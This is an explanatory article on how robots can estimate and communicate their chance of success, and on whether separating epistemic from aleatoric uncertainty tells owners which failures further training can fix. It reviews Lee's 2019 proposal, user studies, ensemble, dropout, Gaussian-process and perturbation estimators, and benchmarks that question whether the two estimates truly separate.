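# Communicating a robot's uncertainty so that users know which failures more training can fix

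## What does a robot's uncertainty tell the person who uses it?

Many robots now learn their tasks from examples, and some can estimate their chance of success before starting a task. Researchers call this proficiency self-assessment. It matters because people who misjudge a robot's ability either give it work it cannot do or leave it idle. The estimate can be uncertain because the robot has had too few relevant examples or because the outcome depends on something its sensors do not pick up. In *Self-assessing and Communicating Manipulation Proficiency Through Active Uncertainty Characterization* (2019), the roboticist Michael Lee proposed that distinguishing these two causes would show users which of a robot's limitations further training could remove.

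Suppose a home robot puts away cups. It handles ordinary dry mugs well but fails on a glass mug, because it never trained on anything like one. It sometimes drops wet cups, which look the same as dry ones to its camera. It cannot put anything on the top shelf, because its arm is too short.

A robot's owner can respond to a failure by giving the robot more examples, or by changing the surroundings or the hardware, for example by drying the cups first, clearing a lower shelf or fitting a longer arm. The owner can also let the robot carry on and stand by to catch the cup, or stop using it for that job. More examples are the obvious thing to try for the glass mug. They would do little for the wet cups, where a towel would help more, and nothing for the top shelf, which the robot's arm is too short to reach. An owner who does not know why the robot fails could spend an afternoon trying to teach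 it to reach that shelf.

Giving a robot more examples also takes people's time and can reduce their privacy. According to *NEO Home Robot*, 1X's product page for its humanoid, owners can schedule an expert to guide the robot through a chore it has not learned, which gets the chore done and helps the robot learn. MarketWatch's *Can a $55,000 robot load the dishwasher?* (2026) describes a cleaning service from the startup Tau, whose staff steer the robots remotely and can see into customers' homes. Tau keeps the service cheap because it wants the data, since there is no existing archive of movements such as the best way to grip a cup. People who provide examples in these ways would like to know beforehand whether the examples will help.

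### The terms

A robot's *policy* is the learned rule that turns what it senses, and any instruction, into actions. *Training* fits the policy to data. Much of that data is *demonstrations*, recordings of a person performing the task or guiding the robot through it. *Proficiency* is the probability that a given policy succeeds at a task under given conditions, so one robot has many proficiencies. The cup robot's might be 0.95 for dry mugs, 0.5 for wet ones and 0 for the top shelf.

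Norton, Admoni and colleagues give a fuller definition of proficiency in *Metrics for Robot Proficiency Self-assessment and Communication of Proficiency in Human-robot Teams* that adds a time limit, a set of variations in the environment and a standard the result must meet. By that definition, a robot that takes ten minutes over each cup may not be proficient even if it never drops one. The simpler definition is enough for most of what follows.

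*Epistemic uncertainty* comes from what a model has not learned, and suitable further data can in principle reduce it. *Aleatoric uncertainty* comes from variation that the model's inputs cannot predict, and more examples of the same kind do not reduce it. In *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) give the example of someone who speaks no Swahili and might give even odds on whether "kichwa" means head or tail, just as they would on a coin toss. A dictionary would remove their uncertainty about the word, but no book would help them predict the toss.

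The glass mug is like the word, but the wet cups are only partly like the coin, because whether a cup is wet is a fact that the robot's camera can't detect. Hüllermeier and Waegeman stress that the two kinds of uncertainty depend on the setting, including which inputs the model receives, and that a new input can turn aleatoric uncertainty into epistemic. With a moisture sensor, the cup robot could learn a firmer grip for wet cups. It would need demonstrations with wet cups, so the owner would have more teaching to do for a while. Calling uncertainty aleatoric means that more of the same data won't reduce it, but the owner can still use the towel or add the sensor.

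The top shelf fits neither description, because the robot will certainly fail there every time, and good self-assessment software would report that. Norton and colleagues make this point when they separate uncertainty from predicted performance, since a robot can be highly confident that a sequence of actions will fail. An owner who took low uncertainty as a sign of success would wrongly expect the robot to manage the top shelf.

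### Why "50% likely to succeed" is not enough

Suppose the robot displays "50% likely to succeed" both when the owner hands it the glass mug and when the owner hands it a wet cup. The figure for the wet cup might be based on several hundred attempts, with the robot dropping the cup in half of them, while the figure for the glass mug might be based on no attempts.

If $q$ is the robot's true chance of success, software with no evidence about glass mugs might treat every value of $q$ from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. The average of those values is 1/2, and their variance, which measures how widely they spread, is 1/12. After hundreds of attempts with wet cups, the software can estimate that $q$ is very close to 1/2. The average is again 1/2, but the variance is almost zero, so a display that shows only the average hides the difference. Hüllermeier and Waegeman make the same comparison between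 a coin known to be fair and a coin about which nothing is known, and conclude that epistemic uncertainty has been "averaged out".

The lost information is the part most useful to the owner, because it shows where more training could help. A few attempts with the glass mug could move its estimated chance of success close to 0 or 1, and a few demonstrations might make the robot good at handling it. Another fifty attempts with wet cups would barely change the estimate for those.

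Published success rates have the same gap. Hart (2026), in *Robot Cleaning Service Gatsby Launches at $150 Per Clean*, reports that Helix 2.5, a model from the robot maker Figure AI, succeeded at 56% of its tasks across 30 unfamiliar homes in September 2026. It made beds successfully 67% of the time and tidied toys 40% of the time. These figures can help someone choose which chore to hand over today, but they do not show whether the robot fails on toys because it has seen too few kinds of toy or because toys lie in heaps that hide what is underneath. They also do not show whether it succeeds 40% of the time in every home, or nearly always in some homes and almost never in others.

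People who work with a robot that reports only how confident it is would probably notice that it doesn't explain why. In an example from Norton and colleagues, a robot fetching screws for a gearbox says it is unlikely to pick up a bin without dropping it, and the person asks why its confidence is low. Much of the work on how robots should express uncertainty doesn't address that question. *Understanding the Uncertainty Loop of Human-Robot Interaction* (Leusmann, Wang and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a person's uncertainty from a robot's, and having uncertainty from expressing it. But it treats the robot's own uncertainty as one quantity, the accuracy of its predictions, and leaves open whether people understand the gestures and tones of voice that might convey it.

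But one number is sometimes enough. If guests are at the door and the owner only has time to hand the robot a wet cup or put it away personally, 50% is all the owner needs to know. Hüllermeier and Waegeman concede that the source of an agent's uncertainty may not matter when the agent has to decide immediately. The source starts to matter when someone can postpone the decision, decline to make it, or gather more information, as an owner can when deciding whether to train a robot.

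### Lee's 2019 proposal

Lee wrote the proposal as a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University, for a workshop at the 2019 conference on human-robot interaction. It concerns manipulation, meaning robot arms that handle objects, and it starts from a policy $\pi$ that has already finished training and stays fixed. A state $\mu$ describes the surroundings. For a task with toy blocks, it might list how many blocks there are, where they lie, how heavy they are and how much friction they have. If $\Omega$ is the set of outcomes that count as success, then the robot's proficiency in that state is

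$$p(\pi(\mu) \in \Omega),$$

the probability that running the policy there ends in success. Averaging this over many states, with more weight on the common ones, gives an overall success rate.

Lee then adds a second quantity, confidence in the proficiency estimate, measured by the variance of that probability. A large variance means low confidence. This partly solves the problem of showing only "50%", because the user would now see "50%, low confidence" for the glass mug and "50%, high confidence" for the wet cup.

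To explain why a robot's confidence is low, Lee suggests using standard techniques to estimate its epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. Lee claims that together these estimates show a person which uncertainties further training can reduce and which it cannot. The person would thereby gain "a better understanding of the current and future limitations of the learned policy". The distinction is supposed to forecast what the cup robot could become, whereas proficiency describes only its current state.

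If the state $\mu$ described everything that affects the outcome, the probability of success in that state would be one fixed number that already accounted for chance, and any variance in the estimate could only come from lack of knowledge. Aleatoric uncertainty about proficiency therefore requires a state description that omits something. If it omits whether the cup is wet, cups with identical descriptions will have different chances of falling, however many examples the robot collects. Lee's wording allows for this, since he traces aleatoric uncertainty to "unmodeled variables". Identifying the type of uncertainty is not automatically enough to predict whether training will help, because a thousand trials of a fixed policy would measure its success rate precisely without improving it.

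To keep the message short, the robot in the proposal would search for the boundary between conditions where its proficiency estimate is certain and conditions where it is not, then identify which features of the surroundings matter most there. A photograph in the proposal shows how a user might apply this knowledge by changing the surroundings to suit the robot, without any training. Two columns of an arch are made of loose blocks, so the user steadies them by hand and leaves the robot to place the final blocks, which it does well on a stable base.

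### The experiment Lee outlined

To test the idea, Lee planned to have people share block tasks with a Baxter, a two-armed research robot. Some tasks would involve building structures such as towers, and others knocking them down so that the blocks fell in a particular direction. The blocks would vary in shape, size, weight and friction, and the structures in height and stability, so that some tasks were harder and some more subject to chance. Each completed task would earn a reward, which would be higher if the robot did it than if the person did. Participants would decide which tasks to give the robot, aiming for the highest total score.

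Lee planned to measure how much participants said they trusted the robot, on a rating scale, and how often they used it. A participant with well-calibrated trust would use the robot in proportion to the expected reward. Using it more than that would count as overtrust, and using it less as undertrust. This standard is slightly odd because following it can lower a participant's score. Suppose a tower earns 10 points if the robot builds it and 6 if the person does, a failed tower earns nothing, and the person never fails. Someone who wants the highest score should then hand over every tower for which the robot's proficiency is above 0.6 and none for which it is below, rather than use the robot gradually more as its proficiency rises.

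A bigger problem is that the calculation doesn't depend on the kind of uncertainty. At a proficiency of 0.5, the participant should build the tower personally, whether that number reflects the robot's ignorance or slippery blocks. The policy stays fixed, no one trains the robot, and the outline includes no question about what training would change. So the experiment could have shown that self-assessment helps people decide when to use a robot, but it would not have tested the claim about future limitations. Testing that claim would require showing participants the two kinds of uncertainty, asking them to predict which tasks the robot would get better at, and then training the robot and showing them the results.

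There is no sign that Lee ran even the simpler version. He did work on a related problem for a time. Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's project page, *Robot Self-Assesment (MURI)*, says he worked on conveying confidence in proficiency through interval estimates. But the representative publications in Lee's curriculum vitae include no follow-up to the proposal, and the later ones mostly concern a different problem. In his doctoral thesis, *Improving the Transparency of Agent Decision Making to Humans Using Demonstrations* (2024), the machine gives the demonstrations instead of the person. Participants watch a simulated agent move around a grid and infer what it values, such as how long a detour it will take to avoid mud. The three projects he describes in AIhub's *Interview with Mike Lee* (2024) all belong to that line of work. His research statement, *Making Robot Policies Transparent to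 Humans Through Demonstrations*, comes closest to the earlier question. It suggests as future work that a robot still in training could show its teachers what it has got wrong so that they can correct it.

*Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed, 2022) describes an experiment by other researchers that is fairly close to the 2019 outline. The 155 participants, recruited online, had to get a simulated robot across a grid. They could drive it themselves or switch to automatic control, and they earned more if they left the driving to the robot and it arrived safely. Driving into a crater ended the task. Debris knocked the robot into a random neighbouring square if it was driving itself. Before some of the tasks, the software ran 100 simulated journeys and summarised the results for some participants in a single phrase,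 on a five-step scale from "very bad" to "very good" confidence. Other participants saw a phrase chosen at random.

Teams failed significantly less often when the robot accurately reported its confidence than when it gave no report, although participants also abandoned more tasks when they saw a report. People drove the robot themselves more when it reported low confidence and less when it reported high confidence. Their stated trust in the robot rose only slightly, and the increase could easily be due to chance. Conlon and colleagues noticed that people tended to follow the report whether or not it was accurate, which is a reason to be careful about what a robot reports.

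That is decent evidence, at least in a simple simulated task, for the part of Lee's idea that concerns present limitations, but not for the part about future ones. The software planned its route with an exact model of how the robot moved, so the uncertainty in its accurate reports came from the debris, which was a matter of chance. More training would not have helped, but a participant who saw "bad confidence" had no reason to ask about this and no way to learn it.

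## How does a robot estimate the two kinds of uncertainty?

Before a robot can tell its owner why it is unsure, its software has to separate the total uncertainty into two kinds, aleatoric and epistemic. Most methods do this by comparing the predictions of several models. If every model predicts that the outcome could go either way, the software classifies the uncertainty as aleatoric. It classifies the uncertainty as epistemic if the models' predictions conflict, since more data should show which model is right.

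### Dividing the variance

The usual formula is the law of total variance, a standard result in probability. Lee and Har (2026), in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, apply it to robot policies. Slightly simplified, it reads

$$\operatorname{Var}(a \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[\operatorname{Var}(a \mid x, \theta)\big] + \operatorname{Var}_{\theta}\big(\mathbb{E}[a \mid x, \theta]\big).$$

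Here $x$ is the robot's input, such as a camera image and an instruction, $a$ is whatever the model predicts, and $\theta$ is the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Many settings of $\theta$ could fit the same training data. The subscript $\theta$ means that an average ($\mathbb{E}$) or a variance ($\operatorname{Var}$) is taken over those settings, weighted by how plausible the data make each one.

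The aleatoric term, $\mathbb{E}_{\theta}[\operatorname{Var}(a \mid x, \theta)]$, is the variance in $a$ that would remain if the correct parameter setting were known, averaged over the possible settings. The epistemic term, $\operatorname{Var}_{\theta}(\mathbb{E}[a \mid x, \theta])$, measures how much the average prediction differs between settings.

Suppose five models predict whether the cup robot will put a cup away safely, with $a = 1$ for success and $a = 0$ for failure. If a model predicts success with probability $p$, the variance of $a$ is $p(1-p)$. In case A, a wet cup, all five models predict success with probability 0.5. Each model's variance is 0.25, so the aleatoric term is 0.25. The epistemic term is zero because the predictions are identical. In case B, the glass mug, the predicted probabilities are 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9.

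| Case B | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted chance of success, $p$ | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Variance the model implies, $p(1-p)$ | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.17 (aleatoric) |
| Squared distance from 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.08 (epistemic) |

The two terms again add up to 0.25, and the robot would report "50%" in both cases. The totals match because the total variance for a yes-or-no outcome with an average prediction of $m$ is always $m(1-m)$. An owner who has seen "50%" therefore learns nothing more from the total.

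In Lee and Har's version, $a$ is an action, such as a movement of the gripper, rather than success or failure, so the split describes uncertainty about which action to take. Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026) note in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies* that people who demonstrate a task may solve it in several valid ways. If half of them lift a mug by the handle and half by the rim, a policy's actions will vary even though both grips work. Five models might also all choose the same grip for a wet cup, and the robot would still drop it half the time. Michael Lee's 2019 proposal was about uncertainty over success. Uncertainty over actions is an indirect substitute, so someone has to check it against real failures.

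### Where the several models come from

Software can't run every plausible setting of the parameters, so it uses a small sample. The most direct way to get one is to build an ensemble by training the same network several times on the same data, starting from different random parameters each time. The copies' predictions tend to be similar where the data narrowly constrain the answer and to differ elsewhere. Training each copy takes as much computation as training the original, so ensembles usually have only five to ten members.

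*Monte Carlo dropout* needs only one network. Dropout switches off a random selection of the network's units at each training step, and the Monte Carlo version keeps doing this after training. The software feeds in the same image perhaps 50 times with different units off each time, so each pass behaves like a slightly different model. This suits networks trained with dropout, but Lee and Har point out that pretrained vision-language-action models often were not.

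Both methods supply the spread between models. For a yes-or-no outcome, the aleatoric term then follows from each prediction as $p(1-p)$. For a continuous quantity, such as how many millimetres a cup slips in the gripper, a single predicted number implies no variance, so designers give the network a second output. It predicts a mean $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$, and training minimises

$$\frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\log \sigma^2,$$

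where $y$ is the slip that actually occurred. A larger $\sigma^2$ softens the penalty for a wrong mean but raises the logarithm, so the network does best when $\sigma^2$ is close to the squared error it typically makes on similar inputs.

*A systematic evaluation of uncertainty quantification techniques in deep learning* (2025), a study of optical pulse readings, describes how to combine the network's predicted variance, $\sigma^2$, with dropout. The variance of the predicted means across passes is the epistemic estimate, and the mean of the predicted variances is the aleatoric estimate. If five passes predict slips of 2, 2, 3, 4 and 4 mm, each with $\sigma^2 = 1$, the epistemic estimate is 0.8 and the aleatoric estimate is 1. However, $\sigma^2$ includes any error the network keeps making, even errors that a better network would avoid. It is also unreliable for inputs far from the training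 data.

A *Gaussian process* takes a different route. It assumes that similar inputs have similar outputs, so its uncertainty grows with distance from the training examples. In ordinary use this growing variance is the epistemic term, and a separate noise variance supplies the aleatoric one. Keller and colleagues compute only the epistemic term, for a small vision-language-action model called SmolVLA that they leave unchanged. They take the model's internal representation of each training observation, a list of numbers $z$, and measure the similarity between two of them as

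$$k(z, z') = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert z - z' \rVert^2}{2\ell^2}\right).$$

This is 1 for identical observations and close to 0 for very different ones, and $\ell$ sets how quickly similarity fades. The uncertainty of a new observation is

$$u(z) = 1 - k(z, Z)\,(K + \lambda I)^{-1}\,k(Z, z),$$

where $Z$ contains the training representations, $K$ their similarities to one another, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\lambda$ is a small allowance for noise. With just one training example, at similarity $s$, the formula shrinks to $1 - s^2/(1+\lambda)$. If $\lambda = 0.01$, an identical observation scores about 0.01, one with similarity 0.5 scores 0.75, and a completely unfamiliar one scores 1.

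The glass mug should therefore score near 1 and a dry mug near 0, provided that the network represents them differently. If it maps both to nearly the same numbers, the glass mug's score stays low and the owner gets no warning. The formula also uses no record of what happened to any cup, so it measures only unfamiliarity. Keller and colleagues could compute the score up to about 50 times faster than one from two full policies. They can also score the camera image, the instruction and the robot's joint positions separately, so an owner could learn that the mug is unfamiliar but the instruction isn't.

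### The version for categories

Variance makes no sense when the prediction is a category, such as cup, plate or bowl. Classifiers use *entropy* instead, which measures how evenly a prediction spreads over the possible answers. For probabilities $p_k$ it is $H = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$, so an even choice between two answers has an entropy of 1 bit and a certain answer has 0. The matching decomposition is

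$$H(Y) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[H(Y \mid \theta)\big] + I(Y;\theta).$$

$Y$ is the category, and the total uncertainty $H(Y)$ is the entropy of the models' averaged prediction. The aleatoric term is the average of the models' separate entropies. The epistemic term is the difference between the two, called the *mutual information* $I(Y;\theta)$, which measures how much someone would learn about the category from knowing the right parameters. In case A of the cup example, the total of 1 bit is all aleatoric. In case B, it divides into 0.74 bits aleatoric and 0.26 bits epistemic, a slightly different proportion from the variance version's 0.17 and 0.08.

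Some robots can use this directly because their actions are categories. OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model, divides each of seven components of a movement into 256 bins and assigns a probability to every bin. However, measuring disagreement takes more than one model, and *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (Römer, Seeliger and colleagues, 2026) explains that the entropy of a single model's probabilities mixes the two kinds of uncertainty.

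Entropy may not even predict failure. *Shifting Uncertainty to Critical Moments* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) averaged OpenVLA's entropy over whole attempts at ten long simulated tasks. The measure was AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen failed attempt has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen success. Random guessing would score 0.5, and the averaged entropy scored 0.468. A robot's uncertainty can be low for most of an attempt and rise only in the second before it drops the cup, so averaging hides the rise. Tang and colleagues got better results by looking for the most uncertain stretch of each attempt.

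### Perturbing one robot model instead of training five

Large robot models are expensive to train even once, but Römer and colleagues train a small ensemble of them. Their policies are *flow-based*, meaning they start from random numbers and refine them in steps into an action. At each step a model computes a direction in which to move the numbers, and Römer and colleagues measure how much the models' directions differ at the same point. They proved that, under some technical conditions, a weighted sum of these differences equals a standard measure of how much two models' distributions of actions diverge.

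Lee and Har avoid the ensemble altogether. They take one trained model and make slightly altered copies of it, without any retraining. For a table of weights $W_0$ inside the network, they draw two narrow tables of random numbers, $A$ and $B$, and set

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{d_{\text{in}}}}\,A B^{\top}.$$

$\sigma$ controls the size of the change and is unrelated to the learned variance above. Dividing by the square root of $d_{\text{in}}$, the number of inputs to the table, stops large tables from changing too much. Multiplying two narrow tables produces a change for every entry in the full table from far fewer random numbers. In the part of the model that interprets images and instructions, Lee and Har change one table this way in every layer except the first. They use four altered copies alongside the original.

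All five models then receive the same observation and, for a flow-based policy, the same random starting numbers. Any difference between their actions must therefore come from their weights, so the method is meant to capture epistemic uncertainty. The software computes the variance of each component of the action across the five models, then averages these variances over the components and over the next several movements. The robot carries out only the original model's action.

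The result approximates the epistemic term only loosely. The law of total variance averages over parameter settings that the training data support, but Lee and Har change the parameters at random and choose $\sigma$ by checking which value best separates failures from successes. The formula also requires each model's average action, while they use the action from a single random start. Their score can rank situations from less to more uncertain, but its scale is arbitrary, so adding it to an aleatoric estimate would not give the total uncertainty.

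The perturbation score predicts failure fairly well. Lee and Har ran 6,000 attempts at simulated household tasks in which they moved objects, changed the scene or altered an object's appearance. The score reached an average AUROC of 0.866, compared with 0.814 for the reverse procedure, which keeps one model fixed and varies the random starting numbers, and so mostly reflects aleatoric variation. They also tested a real arm on a black cup after it had learned from 50 demonstrations with a green one. There the perturbation score reached 0.862, ahead of the reverse procedure at 0.803 but behind a simpler detector of unfamiliar observations at 0.948. The setting of $\sigma$ mattered a lot. In tuning runs with the green cup, raising it from 0.1 to 0.3 cut the AUROC from 0.750 to 0.400, which is worse than chance.

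The score's success at predicting failures doesn't show that it isolates epistemic uncertainty, because a measure of mostly aleatoric variation predicted failures nearly as well in the simulations.

### Do the estimates separate?

Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) object in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* that the entropy measures count much of a model's ignorance as aleatoric uncertainty. When software has no evidence about glass mugs and treats every chance of success as equally plausible, one would expect nearly all of its uncertainty to be epistemic, but the entropy measures assign 0.72 bits to aleatoric and 0.28 to epistemic. The variance version has the same problem, assigning 1/6 to aleatoric and 1/12 to epistemic. An owner who saw either split for a mug the robot had never touched would conclude that training could do little about most of the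 uncertainty.

The arithmetic is correct, and Wimmer and colleagues accept it. Someone who considered every chance of success equally plausible should expect 0.72 bits of uncertainty to remain, on average, after learning the true one. But that figure is a guess about aleatoric uncertainty made in ignorance, and a display would present it as a measurement. Mutual information reaches its maximum only when half the models are certain of success and half are certain of failure. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that it measures conflict between hypotheses better than it measures ignorance.

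They also question whether aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty should add up to total uncertainty. Before any data arrive, total and epistemic uncertainty should both be at their maximum. If those maximums are equal, subtracting epistemic from total uncertainty gives zero aleatoric uncertainty, even if the outcome is as random as a coin toss. They argue that this difference is at best a lower bound on the true aleatoric uncertainty.

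The problem appeared when Wimmer and colleagues trained an ensemble of ten networks to classify small photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard collection with ten classes, first on 1% of the data and then on more. If the estimates worked, the aleatoric one would hold roughly steady or rise towards its true value as data was added. Instead, it fell from 0.71 to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, according to the paper's supplementary figures. With 1% of the data, supposedly irreducible uncertainty made up three quarters of the ensemble's total, but more data of the same kind removed nearly all of it. The epistemic estimate also ended lower, at 0.07, but it first rose from 0.23 to 0.33 when the data doubled from 1% to 2%.

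That result is a problem for a display that tells owners when to stop teaching, but it depends on the method. On handwritten digits, Wimmer and colleagues also tried a *Laplace approximation*, which estimates how much a single trained network's weights could change and still fit the data. With 1% of the data, it gave an epistemic uncertainty of 0.77 and an aleatoric uncertainty of 0.01, roughly as theory predicts.

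### Adding data and adding noise

De Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2026) ran a more systematic test in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*. They changed one kind of uncertainty at a time and checked which estimate moved. In one experiment, they retrained classifiers on seven amounts of data, from 1% to 100%. The epistemic estimate should fall as data are added, while the aleatoric estimate stays level. In the other, they kept the inputs the same and randomly swapped the labels of a growing share of the training examples, from none to all in steps of 10%. The aleatoric estimate should then rise and the epistemic estimate stay level.

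They summarise the results in an *uncertainty disentanglement error*:

$$\tfrac{1}{4}\Big(|\rho(u_a,U_a)-1| + |\rho(u_e,U_e)-1| + |\rho(u_a,U_e)| + |\rho(u_e,U_a)|\Big).$$

Here $u_a$ and $u_e$ are the aleatoric and epistemic estimates, the capitals are the true quantities, and $\rho$ is correlation. No one can observe the true quantities, so the loss of accuracy in each experiment serves as a proxy for them. The error is zero if each estimate correlates perfectly with its own true quantity and not at all with the other. If software reported total uncertainty for both estimates, each could correlate perfectly with both true quantities, which would give an error of 0.5.

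De Jong and colleagues averaged the error over two image datasets, a table of wine measurements and a set of brain recordings. They tried both the entropy measures and a version of the learned variance output adapted to classification.

| How the several models arise | Error, entropy measures | Error, learned variance |
|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout, 50 passes | 0.460 | 0.729 |
| Switching off single connections, 50 passes | 0.459 | 0.564 |
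| Drawing weights from a learned spread | 0.363 | 0.507 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.434 | 0.590 |

The entropy measures do only slightly better than reporting the total uncertainty as the estimate for both kinds, and the learned variance does worse. Most of the entropy measures' error comes from estimates that respond to the wrong cause of uncertainty. With learned variance, adding label noise to the CIFAR-10 photographs raised both estimates.

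The aleatoric estimate also went wrong in these experiments, but in the opposite direction from Wimmer and colleagues' result. On CIFAR-10 it rose as the data grew. Training length may explain the difference. De Jong and colleagues trained for more passes when they had less data, and long training on a few examples can make a network overconfident, which lowers the entropy of its predictions. If so, changing the training schedule could change the "irreducible" share that an owner sees.

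The most encouraging result came from ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, where an ensemble had an error of 0.248. Its epistemic estimate followed the amount of data closely and hardly responded to label noise (correlation 0.015), but its aleatoric estimate still tracked the amount of data (correlation 0.947 in magnitude). A robot's owner would therefore have more reason to trust the message "more examples should help" than "more examples won't help". However, the test measures averages over a whole dataset, while an owner needs to know about a particular object, such as a mug. De Jong and colleagues warn that the test doesn't guarantee correct labels for individual images.

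In another experiment, closer to the glass mug example, they left one class out of training and checked whether each estimate could identify its members. The epistemic estimate should identify them, while the aleatoric estimate should do no better than chance. For ensembles with the entropy measures, the average AUROC was 0.741 for the epistemic estimate and 0.743 for the aleatoric one. Both estimates rose for the unseen class, so an owner could not have used the split to tell that the object was new.

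### Replies and improved estimators

De Jong and colleagues argue that a correlation between the two estimates proves little by itself, because the true quantities may also be correlated. For example, wet cups could be both unpredictable and rare in the training data, and good estimates of both kinds of uncertainty would then be high. Researchers had previously taken such a correlation as a sign that the estimates had failed. De Jong and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark that found rank correlations of at least 0.88 on CIFAR-10 and 0.78 on ImageNet.

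In *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) kept the inputs of 13 real tables of data but generated the outcomes themselves, so they knew how much uncertainty of each kind there was. The true amounts of the two kinds had an average rank correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.36 for estimates from an ordinary ensemble and 0.50 for estimates from dropout. By this standard, the two kinds are less tangled than earlier work suggested.

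Even untangled estimates can be wrong. Across 17 methods and 312 tasks, rank correlations with the true values ranged from 0.16 to 0.69 for the epistemic estimates and from 0.42 to 0.86 for the aleatoric estimates. The best methods were both variants of the Gaussian process. One reason for the weaker epistemic results is that Wizgall and colleagues count a model's own systematic error as epistemic uncertainty. Disagreement between models cannot reveal such an error if they all make it. For example, five policies that have all learned to reach for a mug's handle on the right will agree even when the handle is on the left.

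Wizgall and colleagues found another gap when they tested whether models trained on white wines could recognise red ones as unfamiliar. Most methods did this easily when the red wines lay far from the training data. The researchers then chose red and white wines that were equally far from it, so that only unusual combinations of properties set the reds apart. The two methods that had done best fell close to chance, with AUROCs of 0.53 and 0.55, while ordinary ensembles did best, at 0.67. A robot that can recognise an unfamiliar object might therefore fail to notice that a familiar one is in an unusual arrangement.

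Several newer estimators are designed to separate the two kinds. *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) trains one part of a network to predict avoidable error (epistemic) and another to predict where the labels stay ambiguous (aleatoric). On five benchmarks, this made the two estimates much less correlated, and the aleatoric estimates followed human disagreement. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) also learns ambiguity separately, and it estimates epistemic uncertainty from disagreement between several outputs of one model. Those outputs diverged when the model was wrong. *HybridFlow* (2025) uses a single model and reports low correlations between the two estimates on three numerical datasets.

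The evidence that the estimates follow ambiguity and error is more persuasive than the low correlations between the estimates, because the true quantities can be correlated. Using structural separation in a robot would also require a new kind of data. An image dataset can record that ten people disagreed about a picture. The nearest equivalent for the cup robot would be many attempts with cups that look identical to its camera, so that it could learn where outcomes vary for reasons the camera cannot detect.

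Robots also tend to start from pretrained models, which may make the two kinds of uncertainty harder to separate. De Jong and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of a network pretrained on ImageNet on a new dataset, CIFAR-10, much as engineers adapt a general robot model to a new task. The disentanglement error was 0.545, compared with 0.332 for networks trained from scratch and 0.5 for reporting total uncertainty as both estimates. The epistemic estimates were very small, and each estimate had a correlation above 0.9 with the cause of the other kind of uncertainty. The three copies shared a starting point, so their predictions probably differed little.

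Lee and Har's altered copies also share a starting point, although the random changes make them disagree somewhat. Testing their score in the same way would mean retraining a robot policy on fewer demonstrations, which should raise the score, and then on demonstrations with inconsistent actions, which should not change it.

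## Does high epistemic uncertainty mean that more training will fix the failure?

Even a perfect estimate of epistemic uncertainty would not be enough for the owner to know whether teaching the robot will help. The estimate describes what some model has yet to learn, but learning it may not stop the robot from dropping mugs. There are several possible reasons for this, and better methods of separating epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty would address only some of them.

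### Which model is uncertain?

In Lee's proposal, the policy is already trained and stays fixed. A separate model, the assessor, predicts whether the policy will succeed, and the uncertainty is in the assessor's predictions. The policy learned from demonstrations, while the assessor learns from attempts that succeeded or failed. Lee claims that the two kinds of uncertainty show what "further training" can reduce. This is reasonable for the assessor, but it doesn't follow that they show what the policy would still be unable to do after more training.

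In the glass mug example, the five models' predicted chances of success ran from 0.1 to 0.9. Suppose the robot now tries the mug 200 times and all five models come to agree on 0.1. The epistemic estimate falls from 0.08 to zero. The extra data has removed the disagreement, as expected of epistemic uncertainty, but the robot still drops the mug nine times out of ten.

The high estimate of epistemic uncertainty could not have predicted an improvement anyway. If the five models are equally plausible, the attempts are equally likely to reveal a true success rate of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9. These rates average 0.5, the same as the original prediction. For any assessor that follows the rules of probability and watches a fixed policy, the expected prediction after new evidence equals the current prediction. The evidence is still useful, because an owner who learns that the success rate is 0.1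 can keep the mug away from the robot.

Low epistemic uncertainty does not mean that more training is pointless, either. After the 200 attempts, the assessor's epistemic uncertainty is zero, yet a dozen demonstrations with glass mugs might raise the robot's success rate to 0.9. An owner who assumed that training was pointless would give up on a failure that it could fix.

The policy's own uncertainty is a more relevant measure, since the policy learns from demonstrations. But a policy can have high confidence in its grip and still drop the cup. *CalVLA* (2026) notes that imitating demonstrated actions does not explicitly teach a model whether its behaviour will succeed. It therefore retrains the policy on the outcomes of attempts, so that the policy's confidence in its actions is higher for successful attempts than for failed ones.

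Unfamiliarity is also an unreliable guide to failure. A mug in a new colour may be unfamiliar to the robot but easy to lift, and Keller and colleagues accept that unfamiliarity does not imply failure. Their score falls for situations similar to a new demonstration as soon as the software includes that demonstration, even if the robot learned nothing useful from it, so a falling score is not evidence that the robot has improved. *VLAConf* (2026) scores how well successful demonstrations support a situation, and separately uses recorded outcomes to calibrate a probability of success.

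### Failure without uncertainty

The top shelf is a simpler counterexample to the inference. If the robot has a 0.02 chance of reaching it, the total variance is 0.02 × 0.98, or about 0.02, and neither component can be larger than that. The total variance is the same for a dry mug that the robot puts away 98% of the time.

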